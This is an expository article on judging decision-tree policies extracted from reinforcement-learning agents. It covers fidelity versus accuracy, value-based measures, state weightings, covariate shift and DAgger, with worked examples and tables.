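# Fidelity and accuracy when a readable policy is extracted from a black-box reinforcement-learning agent

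## What do fidelity and accuracy mean, and why can they conflict?

Policy extraction approximates a trained reinforcement-learning agent with a model that people can read, most often a decision tree. The agent's own rule for choosing actions is usually a neural network, whose many numerical weights mean little to a human reader. Researchers call that network the black box and the readable copy the white box. The two usual measures of the copy's quality come from an older field, the extraction of rules from neural-network classifiers. Fidelity is how often the copy agrees with the original, and accuracy is how often the copy is right. The two are equal if the original is always right, but they can conflict if it makes mistakes. Neither has an obvious definition for a reinforcement-learning agent.

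### Agents, policies and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by observing the state of its environment, taking an action and receiving a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, and the process repeats at the next time step. For example, a robot might move along a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5. Square 0 is an open stairwell, square 4 holds a charging dock, and square 5 is a dead end beyond the dock. The state is the number of the robot's square, and the actions are left and right. The robot starts on square 2 and loses one point for every move. It gains ten points for reaching the dock and loses a further ten for falling down the stairwell. Either event ends the run, which is called an episode.

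Such a problem is formally called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the corridor every move has one certain outcome, but the framework also allows uncertain outcomes, such as on a wet floor where the wheels slip one time in ten.

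A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state. A sensible policy for the robot is to go right on squares 1, 2 and 3 and left on square 5. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on. From square 2, the sensible policy receives −1 for the first move and −1 + 10 for the second, so the return is 8. Many problems discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the return from square 2 would be −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The corridor figures below leave out discounting.

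The value of a state, V_π(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π. Under the sensible policy, squares 3, 2 and 1 have values 9, 8 and 7. The value also depends on the policy, so square 2 has value −12 if the robot always goes left. The expected return from the start of an episode is written J(π). It is 8 for the sensible policy and −12 for the policy that always goes left.

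The Q-value, Q_π(s, a), lets us compare single actions. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. Going left on square 2 loses a point and puts the robot on square 1, so its Q-value under the sensible policy is −1 + 7 = 6, compared with 8 for going right. On square 1, the Q-value is −11 for going left and 7 for going right. Wrongly going left therefore lowers the expected return by 2 points on square 2 and by 18 on square 1.

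### Decision trees as policies

A person can trace a decision tree policy by hand. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007) describe the standard decision tree in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*. Each inner node holds a test that splits the possible inputs into separate groups, and each leaf holds an answer. In a decision tree policy, the inputs are states and the answers are actions. Under the formal definition in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every inner node compares one feature of the state with a constant, so each state ends up at a single leaf. The sensible corridor policy needs only one test, which is whether the square number is below 4. If it is, the agent goes right; otherwise it goes left.

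Real trees are bigger and are fitted to data rather than written by hand. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) used a trained network, the "teacher", to generate a large set of state–action pairs. They then fitted an ordinary classification tree to these pairs to predict the teacher's action from the state. They let the trees grow to as many as 1,024 leaves, too many to read easily, and then pruned them. For CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, they got down to six leaves without losing performance.

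Some people extract a tree so that it can replace the network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses trees because proving that a controller is safe or stable is far easier for a tree than for a deep network. If the tree also performs as well as the network, there is a good case for running the tree instead.

Other people intend to keep the network and want to know what it does. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives several reasons for wanting a learned model to be comprehensible. Users of a medical system may want to see how it reaches its decisions before they trust it, and a scientist may use the model to find a relationship that nobody had noticed in the data. Craven worked mostly on classifiers, but he also extracted trees from a network that had learned to control elevators by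 reinforcement, so policy extraction is about as old as tree extraction.

### The four criteria of 1995

The vocabulary for judging extracted models dates from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which reviewed existing methods for giving neural networks some capacity for explanation. It proposed four criteria for the quality of extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Later authors abbreviate these as FACC.

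Fidelity and accuracy are percentages measured on a test set, the cases that the modeller held back from training. Consistency is the extent to which results match when someone retrains the network and extracts rules again. Dancey and colleagues require the same rule set each time, whereas Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, requires only the same classifications of the test cases. Zhou's requirement is weaker because two trees that look quite different can compute the same function. Comprehensibility is the least precisely defined of the four. In practice researchers count features such as rules, conditions per rule or leaves, and hope that the count reflects how much a reader can understand. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves, concede that a larger tree with clearly understandable attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one.

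Zhou gave the first two criteria a precise form. Let X be the test set, h(x) the desired function (the correct answer for each case x), f_N(x) the function that the network computes, and f_R(x) the function that the extracted rules compute. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

accuracy = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ h(x)}

Fidelity and accuracy are both measured by running the extracted rules on the same cases and counting mismatches. The rules' outputs are compared with the network's outputs for fidelity and with the correct answers for accuracy.

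*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports "accuracy" for reinforcement-learning agents with a discrete set of actions, but it uses the word for the tree's agreement with the black box on test data, which is fidelity in Zhou's terms. Even a copy that matches every output of a network could produce those outputs for different reasons. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) separates external fidelity, which is Zhou's notion, from internal fidelity, which one can estimate by checking whether the two models rank the input features in the same order of importance.

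### How the conflict arises

Suppose a network is wrong on 10 of 100 test cases. Rules that copy it on every case score 100% for fidelity but 90% for accuracy, because they copy the ten mistakes too. Rules that are always right score 100% for accuracy but 90% for fidelity. No rules can score 100% on both, because the network's answer differs from the correct one on those ten cases. Rules that copy six of the mistakes and correct the other four score 96% for fidelity and 94% for accuracy.

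Zhou illustrated the conflict by adding to the test set a case t that the network gets wrong. Adjusting the rules to match the network on t lowers their accuracy, while adjusting them to give the correct answer lowers their fidelity. He called this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. He had encountered it with an earlier algorithm of his, which produced rules with either high fidelity and moderate accuracy or moderate fidelity and high accuracy, depending on its configuration. The FACC criteria gave no reason to prefer either.

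The argument extends to a general limit. Write e_N for the network's error rate, e_R for the error rate of the rules, and δ for the rate at which rules and network disagree (so fidelity is 1 − δ). Mismatch rates behave like distances. If the rules match the network on a case and the network matches the truth, then the rules match the truth as well. An error by the rules therefore requires a disagreement or a network error, which gives e_R ≤ δ + e_N. The same reasoning works from the other two corners of the triangle: δ ≤ e_R + e_N, and e_N ≤ e_R + δ. Put together, the three inequalities say

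|δ − e_N| ≤ e_R ≤ δ + e_N

The rules' error rate, e_R, is at least the gap between the network's error rate, e_N, and the rate δ at which the rules and the network disagree. With full fidelity, δ is zero and e_R equals e_N. If e_N is 10% and fidelity is 97%, the rules are wrong on 7% to 13% of cases.

The left-hand side also shows where the conflict begins. Suppose e_N stays at 10% while fidelity rises. The highest accuracy that any rules could have is 90% at 80% fidelity, 100% at 90% fidelity, and 90% again at full fidelity. The highest possible accuracy therefore rises with fidelity until fidelity equals the network's own accuracy, and the two have to conflict only over the last ten percentage points. For a network that is 99% accurate, they have to conflict only over the last percentage point.

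Real trees fall well inside these limits. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* was one of the first papers to report all three numbers side by side. Its algorithm, Trepan, uses the network as an oracle to label both the training cases and artificial cases whose feature values follow the training data. It generates enough artificial cases to base every split on at least 1,000 cases. It always expands the node where the most cases arrive and the tree's outputs still differ most from the network's. In these tests, trees were limited to 15 inner nodes and averaged between 9 and 12, depending on the task. The last column of the table gives the range of tree accuracy that the inequality permits.

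| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Permitted tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 78.6–90.4% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 76.3–95.1% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 86.5–98.3% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 88.1–96.3% |

The promoter task, in which a model has to recognise the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, has only two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on 14.3% of cases, which works out as nearly 9% where the network was right and nearly 6% where the tree was right. Making the tree a perfect copy of the network would have raised its accuracy by three points, but the tree would then have repeated all the network's mistakes, including those it had avoided.

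A similar pattern appears in knowledge distillation, where a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher" network and neither needs to be readable. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students often match their teachers poorly even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. In self-distillation, the student fails to match the teacher and generalises better as a result. When the teacher is a large ensemble that still performs much better than the student, higher fidelity goes with better generalisation, much as the promoter figures would suggest.

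For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only weak and statistically insignificant correlations between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. This result alone may not show much, because the paper's measure of agreement is text similarity, and two correct solutions can be worded very differently. The teacher's signal did matter, since adding heavy noise to it reduced one student's score from 55.87% to 5.85%.

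### Two reasons to extract, two yardsticks

Zhou resolved the dilemma by asking what the rules were for. He thought the field had confused two goals, which he called rule extraction *using* neural networks and rule extraction *for* neural networks.

Extraction using networks aims to produce a model that is both accurate and readable, and the network is a tool for getting there. Zhou reasons that no learning method is best on every problem, so a network is worth using only where it is more accurate than the alternatives. On his view, people want extraction to keep the network's accuracy and add readability. Agreement with the network is not part of that aim, so Zhou drops fidelity from the evaluation and keeps the other three criteria, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility (ACC). Of his own two configurations, he prefers the more accurate one.

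On all four tasks, the trees that Trepan extracted from the network were more accurate than trees that the standard algorithm C4.5 learned directly from the data. The largest gap was on heart disease, 81.8% to 71.0%. Trepan achieved this by aiming for fidelity to the network at every split. This does not contradict Zhou, who objects to fidelity as a measure of the finished rules. Fidelity has a practical advantage as a training signal, because the network can label any number of artificial cases for which nobody knows the correct answer.

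The aim of extraction for networks is to understand how a particular trained network behaves. The rules should reproduce that behaviour as faithfully as possible, including its mistakes, so Zhou drops accuracy from the criteria, leaving FCC. He also calls rules that are more accurate than the network undesirable for this purpose, because they do not show how the network works. In the example of the 100 cases, the network makes ten mistakes, but someone who looks for them by studying the always-correct rules will find none.

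Zhou cites six earlier studies in which extracted rules generalised better than the network they came from, and the same can happen with agents. Ringer and Tokic extracted a tree from a network that had learned LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The tree scored 233 on average and the network 149. They suggest that the network may have overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better, though they did not test this. The tree is the better choice for landing the spacecraft, but it is less useful for finding out why the network lands badly, because it evidently behaves differently.

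I think Zhou's claim that accuracy is "useless" for understanding a network is slightly too strong, because a difference in accuracy proves that fidelity is imperfect. By the triangle inequality, the rate δ at which the rules and the network disagree is at least the difference between their error rates, |e_R − e_N|. If their accuracies differ by ten points, they must disagree on at least 10% of cases. Equal accuracy does not prove that fidelity is high, since two models can make the same number of mistakes on entirely different cases.

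### What changes when the model acts

Zhou wrote about classifiers, and his formulas rely on two things that reinforcement learning doesn't provide: a desired function h that gives the correct answer for every case, and a test set X that stays the same whichever model one tests.

There is no h because nobody labels the actions. As Craven describes it, a supervised learner gets the right answer with each example, while a reinforcement learner gets only a periodic number that reflects how well it is doing. Suppose the corridor robot first steps left from square 2, then turns round and walks to the dock. It collects 6 points instead of a possible 8, but the reward for the mistaken first step was −1, the same as for a step to the right. We can work out the best action by hand when there are six squares, but we generally can't for a simulated spacecraft, and then we have nothing to use as h(x).

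The test set is unstable because an agent's actions decide which states it meets next, whereas a classifier's answer on one case doesn't affect the next. A robot that follows the sensible corridor policy from square 2 visits only squares 2 and 3 before it docks, so a record of its runs contains no decisions for other squares. If a tree fitted to this record mistakenly sends the robot left from square 2, the robot reaches square 1, beside the stairwell, where one action is worth 7 and the other −11. The record has no entry for that square. This drift away from the training states, known as covariate shift, is one reason Bewley (2020) argued in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* that Zhou's dilemma becomes worse when the black box is an agent.

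## What replaces accuracy when no action is known to be correct?

Accuracy requires a correct answer for every test case, but a Markov decision process supplies only rewards. Bewley therefore proposes judging the white box by the value it earns when it is in control. However, a policy's value varies by state, so a single score has to average over states, and two reasonable ways of averaging can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

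### Why states come without correct actions

Rewards often come late. Chess players learn the result only at the end of the game, and they cannot tell from a loss alone which of their forty moves caused it.

Several actions can also be equally good. Suppose the charging dock is in an open room, three squares east and two squares north of the robot. The robot can reach it by making three moves east and two moves north in any of ten orders. If only one order were counted as correct, a policy that followed another would score lower, even though it reaches the dock in the same number of moves.

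We could loosen the answer key to accept every best action, but we would have to know the best policy to write it. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, too many to work through to find that policy. Often the black box is the best policy available. If we use its actions as the answer key, accuracy becomes the same as fidelity, and we can no longer tell whether the black box was right.

Even a known best policy can be the wrong standard for judging a small tree, because whether an action is correct depends on what the policy will do afterwards. Suppose the best policy takes a short route to the dock that runs along the edge of the stairwell and needs one sharp turn. A tree too small to represent the turn would send the robot down the stairs, so that tree should choose the longer route.

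One could compare values instead of actions, and call one policy better than another if its value is at least as high in every state and higher in some. Often neither of two policies is better in this sense. For example, the smallest possible trees for the corridor have a single leaf, so they always go right or always go left. On squares 1, 2 and 3, the values are 7, 8 and 9 for always going right and −11, −12 and −13 for always going left. On square 5, beyond the dock, always going left is better because the robot docks and earns 9 points. If it always goes right, it pushes against the dead end forever and loses a point each time.

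Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) describe the general problem in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. When every policy is available, one of them is best in every state, but there is usually no such policy once the choice is restricted. "The best available policy" is then undefined until someone decides how much weight to give each state. They were writing about compact representations such as neural networks, but the argument applies more strongly to trees with only a few leaves.

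### Averaging over the white box's own states

Bewley's measure counts each state by how often the white box visits it:

V̄_W = E_{s∼d_W}[V_{π_W}(s)] = Σ_s d_W(s) · V_{π_W}(s)

Here π_W is the white box policy, and V_{π_W}(s) is the expected return when π_W is followed from state s onward. The state distribution d_W(s) is the share of time steps that the white box spends in s when it runs in the environment, and E is the average over states weighted by d_W. In the corridor, the sensible policy spends one step on square 2 and one on square 3, where its values are 8 and 9, so its average value is 8.5.

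Bewley calls this the closest equivalent to accuracy and changes the old acronym FACC to FVCC, with V for value. His return discounts the first reward by γ, whereas the usual definition does not. This multiplies his V̄_W by a constant γ and does not change any ranking.

The average should be taken over the states the white box itself visits. Consider a tree that goes left on squares 1 and 2 and right on square 3. Its values are −11 on square 1, −12 on square 2 and 9 on square 3. From the usual start on square 2, the tree moves the robot to square 1 and then down the stairwell, and its values on those two squares average −11.5. A black box that follows the sensible policy visits squares 2 and 3, where the tree's values average −1.5. This average is higher because it includes the value of docking from square 3, which the tree never reaches. Averaging over the black box's states measures how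 well the white box would do if the black box kept putting it in good positions.

### Tasks that never end

Papers on extraction commonly report the start-state return J(π_W), usually as the average score per episode. Ringer and Tokic's 233 for the tree and 149 for the network are scores of this kind. Bastani and colleagues also define J from a single start state, but with the sign reversed, so lower is better. J is also a weighted average of state values, with all the weight on the states where episodes start.

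That weighting makes little sense for a continuing task, which has no natural end. Naik and colleagues give the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling a data centre's temperature. Such a controller may never revisit its start state, and discounting makes the return from that state depend mostly on the early part of the run. They show that if states are instead weighted by how often the policy visits them, as in Bewley's average, discounting does not change how policies rank.

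The proof needs a stationary distribution. This is a state distribution d with the property that, if we draw the current state from d and let the policy act once, the next state also follows d. For a long-running controller, d(s) is the long-run share of time in state s. Write r(s) for the expected reward on the next step from s, and r̄ for its average over d, which is the average reward per step. The value of a state is its next reward plus the discounted value of whatever state follows:

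V(s) = r(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Now average both sides over d. The left side becomes V̄ and r(s) becomes r̄. Because the next state s′ also follows d, the average of V(s′) is again V̄. This gives

V̄ = r̄ + γV̄, and therefore V̄ = r̄ / (1 − γ)

The average value V̄ is the average reward per step r̄ multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 it is ten times r̄. This factor is the same for every policy, so V̄ and r̄ rank policies in the same order whatever γ is.

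Ranking by J can give a different order. Naik and colleagues use a task with one decision, at a fork. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes return to the fork after five steps and there are no other rewards, always going left averages 0.2 per step and always going right averages 0.4.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
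| Average reward per step | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| V̄ with γ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| J from the fork with γ = 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| V̄ with γ = 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| J from the fork with γ = 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 |

With γ = 0.5, the policy that earns half as much has a far higher J, because most of the discounted return comes from the first payment. The order reverses at a γ of about 0.84. Every finite task has such a threshold, above which the policy with the best discounted value also has the best average reward. Naik and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows in advance. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) similarly criticizes discounted solutions to continuing tasks for depending on where the agent starts.

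Average reward also has a limitation, because events that happen only finitely often don't affect it. A cooling controller that destroys one server in its first hour and then runs perfectly forever has the same average reward as one that runs perfectly from the start. If that loss matters, the evaluation has to report it separately.

### Episodes, where the two measures part

Most test tasks for policy extraction are episodic, and Bewley's definition is meant to cover them too, but it has a problem with them. For example, two policies might both have episodes that always last ten steps and earn a total undiscounted reward of 1. One policy receives the reward on the first step and the other on the last. Each step counts as a separate state.

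Both policies have a J of 1. Under the first policy, the opening state has value 1 and the other nine have value 0 because the agent has already received the reward, so the average over the ten states is 0.1. Under the second policy, the reward is still to come in all ten states, so each has value 1 and the average is 1. V̄_W is therefore ten times higher for the second policy, even though both earn the same amount.

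In an episode of T steps with reward r_t on step t, the two measures are

J = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

V̄_W = (1·r_1 + 2·r_2 + … + T·r_T) / T

The reward on step t is part of the return from every state up to and including that step, so V̄_W counts it t times. Late rewards therefore weigh more than early ones, which is the opposite of discounting. A policy that earns 5 points on the first of ten steps has a V̄_W of 0.5, lower than the V̄_W of 1 for a policy that earns a single point on the last step. The problem doesn't arise in continuing tasks, where the process has no first step and every reward has equally many states before it.

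In *Policy Gradient*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Johnston and Brunskill (2018) divide the measures the same way, using the value of the start state for episodic tasks and either the average value or the average reward per step for continuing ones. Naik and colleagues likewise treat the sum of rewards over an episode as the natural objective in episodic tasks.

For an episodic task, J(π_W) should be reported with the distribution of start states and any discount factor. It measures what the task's designer asked for, and moving a reward earlier or later within an undiscounted episode doesn't change it. For a continuing task, average reward per step is the better choice because it gives the same ranking as V̄_W and doesn't require choosing γ. Bewley's argument still holds with these measures, since he needs only a measure of how well the white box performs when it acts on its own.

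Some tasks can be classified as either episodic or continuing. If the corridor robot starts again as soon as it docks, its task is continuing, and its average reward per step is J divided by the average length of an episode. By that measure, a policy that earns 8 points in two steps beats one that earns 20 in ten. If the robot makes a single run each morning, the second policy is better. Naik and colleagues argue that tasks with extremely long episodes are effectively continuing.

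Unlike accuracy, none of these measures has a fixed scale. The LunarLander tree's score of 233, for example, means little unless it is compared with the network's 149 or the score of a policy that acts at random.

### Estimating value from rollouts

Nobody can calculate J exactly for a realistic task, so researchers estimate it from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the policy in its environment. They put the white box in control, run n episodes from freshly drawn start states, add up the rewards in each and take the mean. In the corridor a single rollout is enough, because nothing is random. Otherwise the scores vary from episode to episode. If their standard deviation is σ, the mean has a standard error of σ/√n, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

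mean ± 1.96 · σ/√n

Suppose a tree's scores have a standard deviation of 80. After 100 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for its mean score is about ±16 points, and narrowing it to ±5 takes nearly 1,000 episodes. If the network's scores vary as much over 100 separate episodes, the interval for the difference between the two policies' means is about ±22. Starting both policies from the same states usually narrows this interval, because an unlucky start tends to lower both scores.

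*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) applies this formula to independent training runs and explains why it reports both the standard deviation and the interval. The standard deviation describes how much single results vary, while the interval describes how uncertain the mean is. A paper that prints only "mean ± standard deviation" leaves out the uncertainty of the mean, and the ± figure does not shrink as the researchers run more episodes.

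The formula relies on a normal approximation, which works badly when failures are rare but greatly reduce the return. Suppose a white box crashes in one episode out of 200 and each crash reduces the return by 1,000 points. Crashes then lower J by 5 points, but a sample of 100 rollouts has about a 61% chance of containing no crashes, in which case the interval doesn't reflect them.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an unavoidable trade-off in which narrower confidence intervals need stronger assumptions, while intervals that avoid assumptions can be too wide to use. A popular compromise is the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and measures how much the mean varies. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow for their stated confidence level. The bootstrap also cannot account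 for failures, such as crashes, that did not occur in the observed runs.

If n counts episodes of one tree, a thousand of them give a good estimate of that tree's J but little evidence about the algorithm that extracted it, which might produce a much worse tree next time. To judge the algorithm, researchers have to repeat the extraction, and also the training of the black box if their claim covers new black boxes. In one example with a deep reinforcement-learning agent, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* found that ten training runs gave a mean far from the true one and that about 30 were enough.

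V̄_W takes more care to estimate. The estimate is the return from each step to the end of its episode, averaged over all steps in all rollouts. Averaging within each episode first can give a different answer if episodes vary in length. Suppose half the episodes last 2 steps, with an average value of 10, and half last 18 steps, with an average value of 0. The mean of the two episode averages is 5, but only a tenth of the white box's steps are in short episodes, so V̄_W is 1.

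The returns within an episode share most of their rewards, so they are far from independent. The error estimate should therefore treat each episode as one measurement, so that 100 episodes of 1,000 steps count as 100 measurements rather than 100,000. A continuing task has no episodes, and the easiest method is to average the rewards over one long run, after discarding the opening stretch in which the start state still matters. Dividing that average by 1 − γ gives V̄_W. To estimate the error, one can cut the run into blocks long enough to be nearly independent and compare the block averages.

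### Similarity of value

Someone who wants the white box to perform like the black box, rather than as well as possible, can compare their values. Bewley calls this similarity of value and writes it as

|V̄_W − V̄_B|

where V̄_B is the black box's average value over the states that it visits itself. Despite the name, a smaller number means greater similarity, and zero is a perfect score. In an episodic task, the same reasoning as before favours |J(π_W) − J(π_B)|. With V̄, a policy that earns 10 points on the first of ten steps matches one that earns a single point on the last, since both average 1.

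Bewley considers similarity of value a valid objective but warns that it does not imply fidelity. For example, suppose a robot starts on square 2, the middle of a five-square corridor with a dock at each end, and the rewards are the same as before. The black box always goes left and the white box always goes right. Both reach a dock in two moves, earn 8 points and have an average value of 8.5, so both versions of the measure are exactly zero. Yet the policies choose opposite actions on every square and occupy different squares after the first move, so someone who used the white box to predict the black box's destination would choose the wrong dock.

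The problem is partly that the measure compares two averages. Comparing the value functions state by state would show a difference here, because square 1 is worth 9 points under the black box and 7 under the white box.

Two policies that always act alike visit the same states and earn the same rewards, so they have equal value. If their measured values differ by more than sampling error can explain, the policies must act differently somewhere. We can't infer how often they differ from the size of the gap, because it also depends on how much each disagreement changes the return. Finding no gap doesn't show that the policies behave identically, and with intervals of ±22 points it may not even show that their values are equal.

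Policies that act differently are especially likely to earn the same score in tasks with a maximum score. Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees that matched the original network's perfect reward on the video game Pong, a simplified version of it, and cart-pole. They wanted a controller that they could verify and use in place of the network, and the perfect scores are good evidence that the trees can replace it. The scores are poor evidence that the trees play the way the network does, because every perfect player of Pong gets the same score however it moves the paddle.

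## On which states should fidelity be measured?

The white box can score the same as the black box while acting differently, so we have to compare their actions to measure fidelity. The two policies may agree in most of the states that one visits but in few of the states that the other visits, so a fidelity percentage means little unless we know which states it was measured on.

For any weighting d of the states, fidelity is

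F_d = Σ_s d(s) · 1[π_W(s) = π_B(s)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if both policies choose the same action in state s and as 0 if they don't. Bewley distinguishes three versions. F_B weights each state by how often the black box visits it (d = d_B), and F_W by how often the white box does (d = d_W). F_interesting uses only states that someone has picked out for a purpose.

F_B and F_W can be far apart, as an example in the corridor shows. Suppose the black box follows the sensible policy and the white box is the tree that goes left on squares 1 and 2 and right on square 3. The black box visits squares 2 and 3, and the tree agrees with it only on square 3, so F_B is 50%. When the tree is in control, it visits squares 2 and 1 and disagrees with the black box on both, so F_W is 0%.

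Papers often give the formula for fidelity without specifying how states are weighted. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026), which both fit readable models to game-playing agents, define fidelity as the share of states in a set S where the two policies choose the same action. This could be any of the three weightings, depending on where S comes from.

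### Which question each version answers

F_B measures how well the white box predicts the black box's actions while the black box is in control. Someone who intends to keep the network and reads the tree to understand it needs this measure, and Bewley calls it the obvious default for that purpose. It is also the easiest to compute, because recordings of the black box already contain the states and its actions. Craven's elevator study was an early example of measuring fidelity this way.

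Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, recorded 5,000 state–action pairs from a network trained on a version of LunarLander with continuously adjustable thrust. They fitted readable models to 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Sixteen fuzzy rules (if–then rules whose conditions can hold to a degree) matched the network on 81.5% of the test pairs, and a decision tree with 16 leaves matched it on 60.1%. Continuous actions almost never agree exactly, so these percentages depend on how close two actions must be to count as a match. Araballi and colleagues also report the mean squared difference between the actions, which needs no such threshold.

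A tree can have a high F_B and still fail completely in a rare situation. If a pedestrian is in the road at one time step in 10,000, a tree that never brakes for pedestrians can still have an F_B of 99.99%, but its fidelity on the states with a pedestrian is 0%. F_interesting measures fidelity on a chosen set of states like these. Bewley suggests choosing states that have a critical influence on the return or that bear on a particular question about the black box. The score depends heavily on who chooses the states, so researchers should fix the selection rule before they see the scores and report it with them.

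F_W measures how often the white box, when it is in control, takes the action the black box would have taken in the same state. It is useful for replacing the black box while keeping its behavior, or for finding out where a replacement goes wrong. To compute F_W, researchers have to run the white box and query the black box in every state the white box reached, so recordings of the black box are not enough.

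"Fidelity" also has an unrelated use in this field. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove or alter the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. A bigger drop counts as higher fidelity. This tests whether the explanation identifies what the agent's performance depends on, and it involves no second policy.

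### How one error leads to others

F_B and F_W differ because of covariate shift, which builds up in a loop:

1. The white box chooses a different action from the black box in a state that both of them visit.
2. That action takes it to a state that the black box rarely or never reaches.
3. The training data contain few examples of such states or none, so the tree applies a rule that it learned from other states.
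4. The rule is more likely to be wrong there, and the next error can take the white box further away.

The policies thus come to differ both in what they do in a given state and in which states they occupy.

Suppose a black box drives a car and never leaves the road. On 1% of steps, at random, a situation comes up in which the white box wrongly drifts off. On all other road steps the two agree. Once off the road, the white box always errs and never returns. The black box's states are all on the road, so F_B is 99%. When the white box drives, it agrees with the black box on step t only if the situation has not come up on any step so far, which has probability 0.99^t. Over 100 steps,

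F_W = (1/100) · Σ 0.99^t ≈ 63%, summing from t = 1 to 100.

With an F_B of 99%, there are about 37 disagreements in 100 steps on average, rather than one. F_W falls as the run gets longer, while F_B stays the same.

| Steps in the run | F_B | F_W |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% |

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the general worst case, a copy that errs with probability ε on the original's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it runs for T steps itself. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer run has more steps on which the copy can first err and more steps left afterwards on which it can keep erring. If the dangerous situation comes up on 0.1% of steps, the white box makes about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 19 in 200,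 so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

The example is extreme because the car can never get back to the road. If a slope returned it after ten steps on average, F_W would settle at about 90% however long the run. Real tasks vary in the same way. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to recordings of an expert, on simulated robots. The cloned policies performed excellently on a task called Reacher but never got above 60% of the expert's performance when controlling a humanoid body. These policies were neural networks, so the limits of small trees cannot explain the poor result on the humanoid.

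F_W can also be higher than F_B. Suppose the road is lined with parking bays, and the black box drives past them but would stay still if it were in one. A white box that always turns into the nearest bay disagrees with the black box at every point on the road, so F_B is 0%. When the white box drives for a 100-step run, it disagrees once, parks, and then agrees for the other 99 steps, so F_W is 99%. F_W is high because the white box avoids nearly all the states that require driving.

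F_B and F_W can differ by at most the total variation distance between d_B and d_W, which is half the sum of |d_B(s) − d_W(s)| over all states. In the 100-step road example, the white box spends about 37% of its time off the road and the black box spends none, so the distance is about 37 percentage points. F_B and F_W differ by just over 36. If both policies visit nearly the same states, it hardly matters which version we compute.

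In practice, one can therefore check whether the white box stays within the states that its training data cover. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) includes such a check for fitted models that stand in for language-model agents in an interacting population. After testing the models' predictions on held-out conditions, it examines whether the inputs that a running population generates fall inside the region that the training data cover, and whether the original behaves consistently across neighbouring training examples there. It then compares the predictions with new runs of the language models, because good coverage makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

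### What dataset aggregation trains on

The usual remedy for covariate shift is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. Applied to policy extraction, it works as follows:

1. Run the black box and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a white box to the record.
3. Put the white box in control and record the states that it visits.
4. Ask the black box which action it would have taken in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
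5. Fit a new white box to all the data so far, and go back to step 3.

After the last round, one keeps the white box that did best in validation. Ross and colleagues also let the original choose the action on some steps in the early rounds, because a poor first copy may reach states that a better one never would.

Their stated aim is an extracted policy that agrees with the original on the states the extracted policy visits, meaning a high F_W. Nobody can fit a tree to that target directly, because changing the tree also changes the states on which it will be tested. DAgger instead trains on the pooled states from all rounds, which follow neither d_B nor d_W.

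To see this in numbers, suppose each round on the road records 100 steps. The black box spends none of them off the road, and the first white box spends about 37. The second has learned from the black box's corrections and spends 5. The pool now has 42 off-road steps out of 300, or 14%. Suppose the third white box, fitted to this pool, spends only 2% of its time off the road. If it agrees with the black box on 99.5% of road steps and 80% of off-road steps, its agreement is

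- 99.5% on the black box's states (F_B),
- 99.1% on its own states (F_W),
- 96.8% on the pooled training data.

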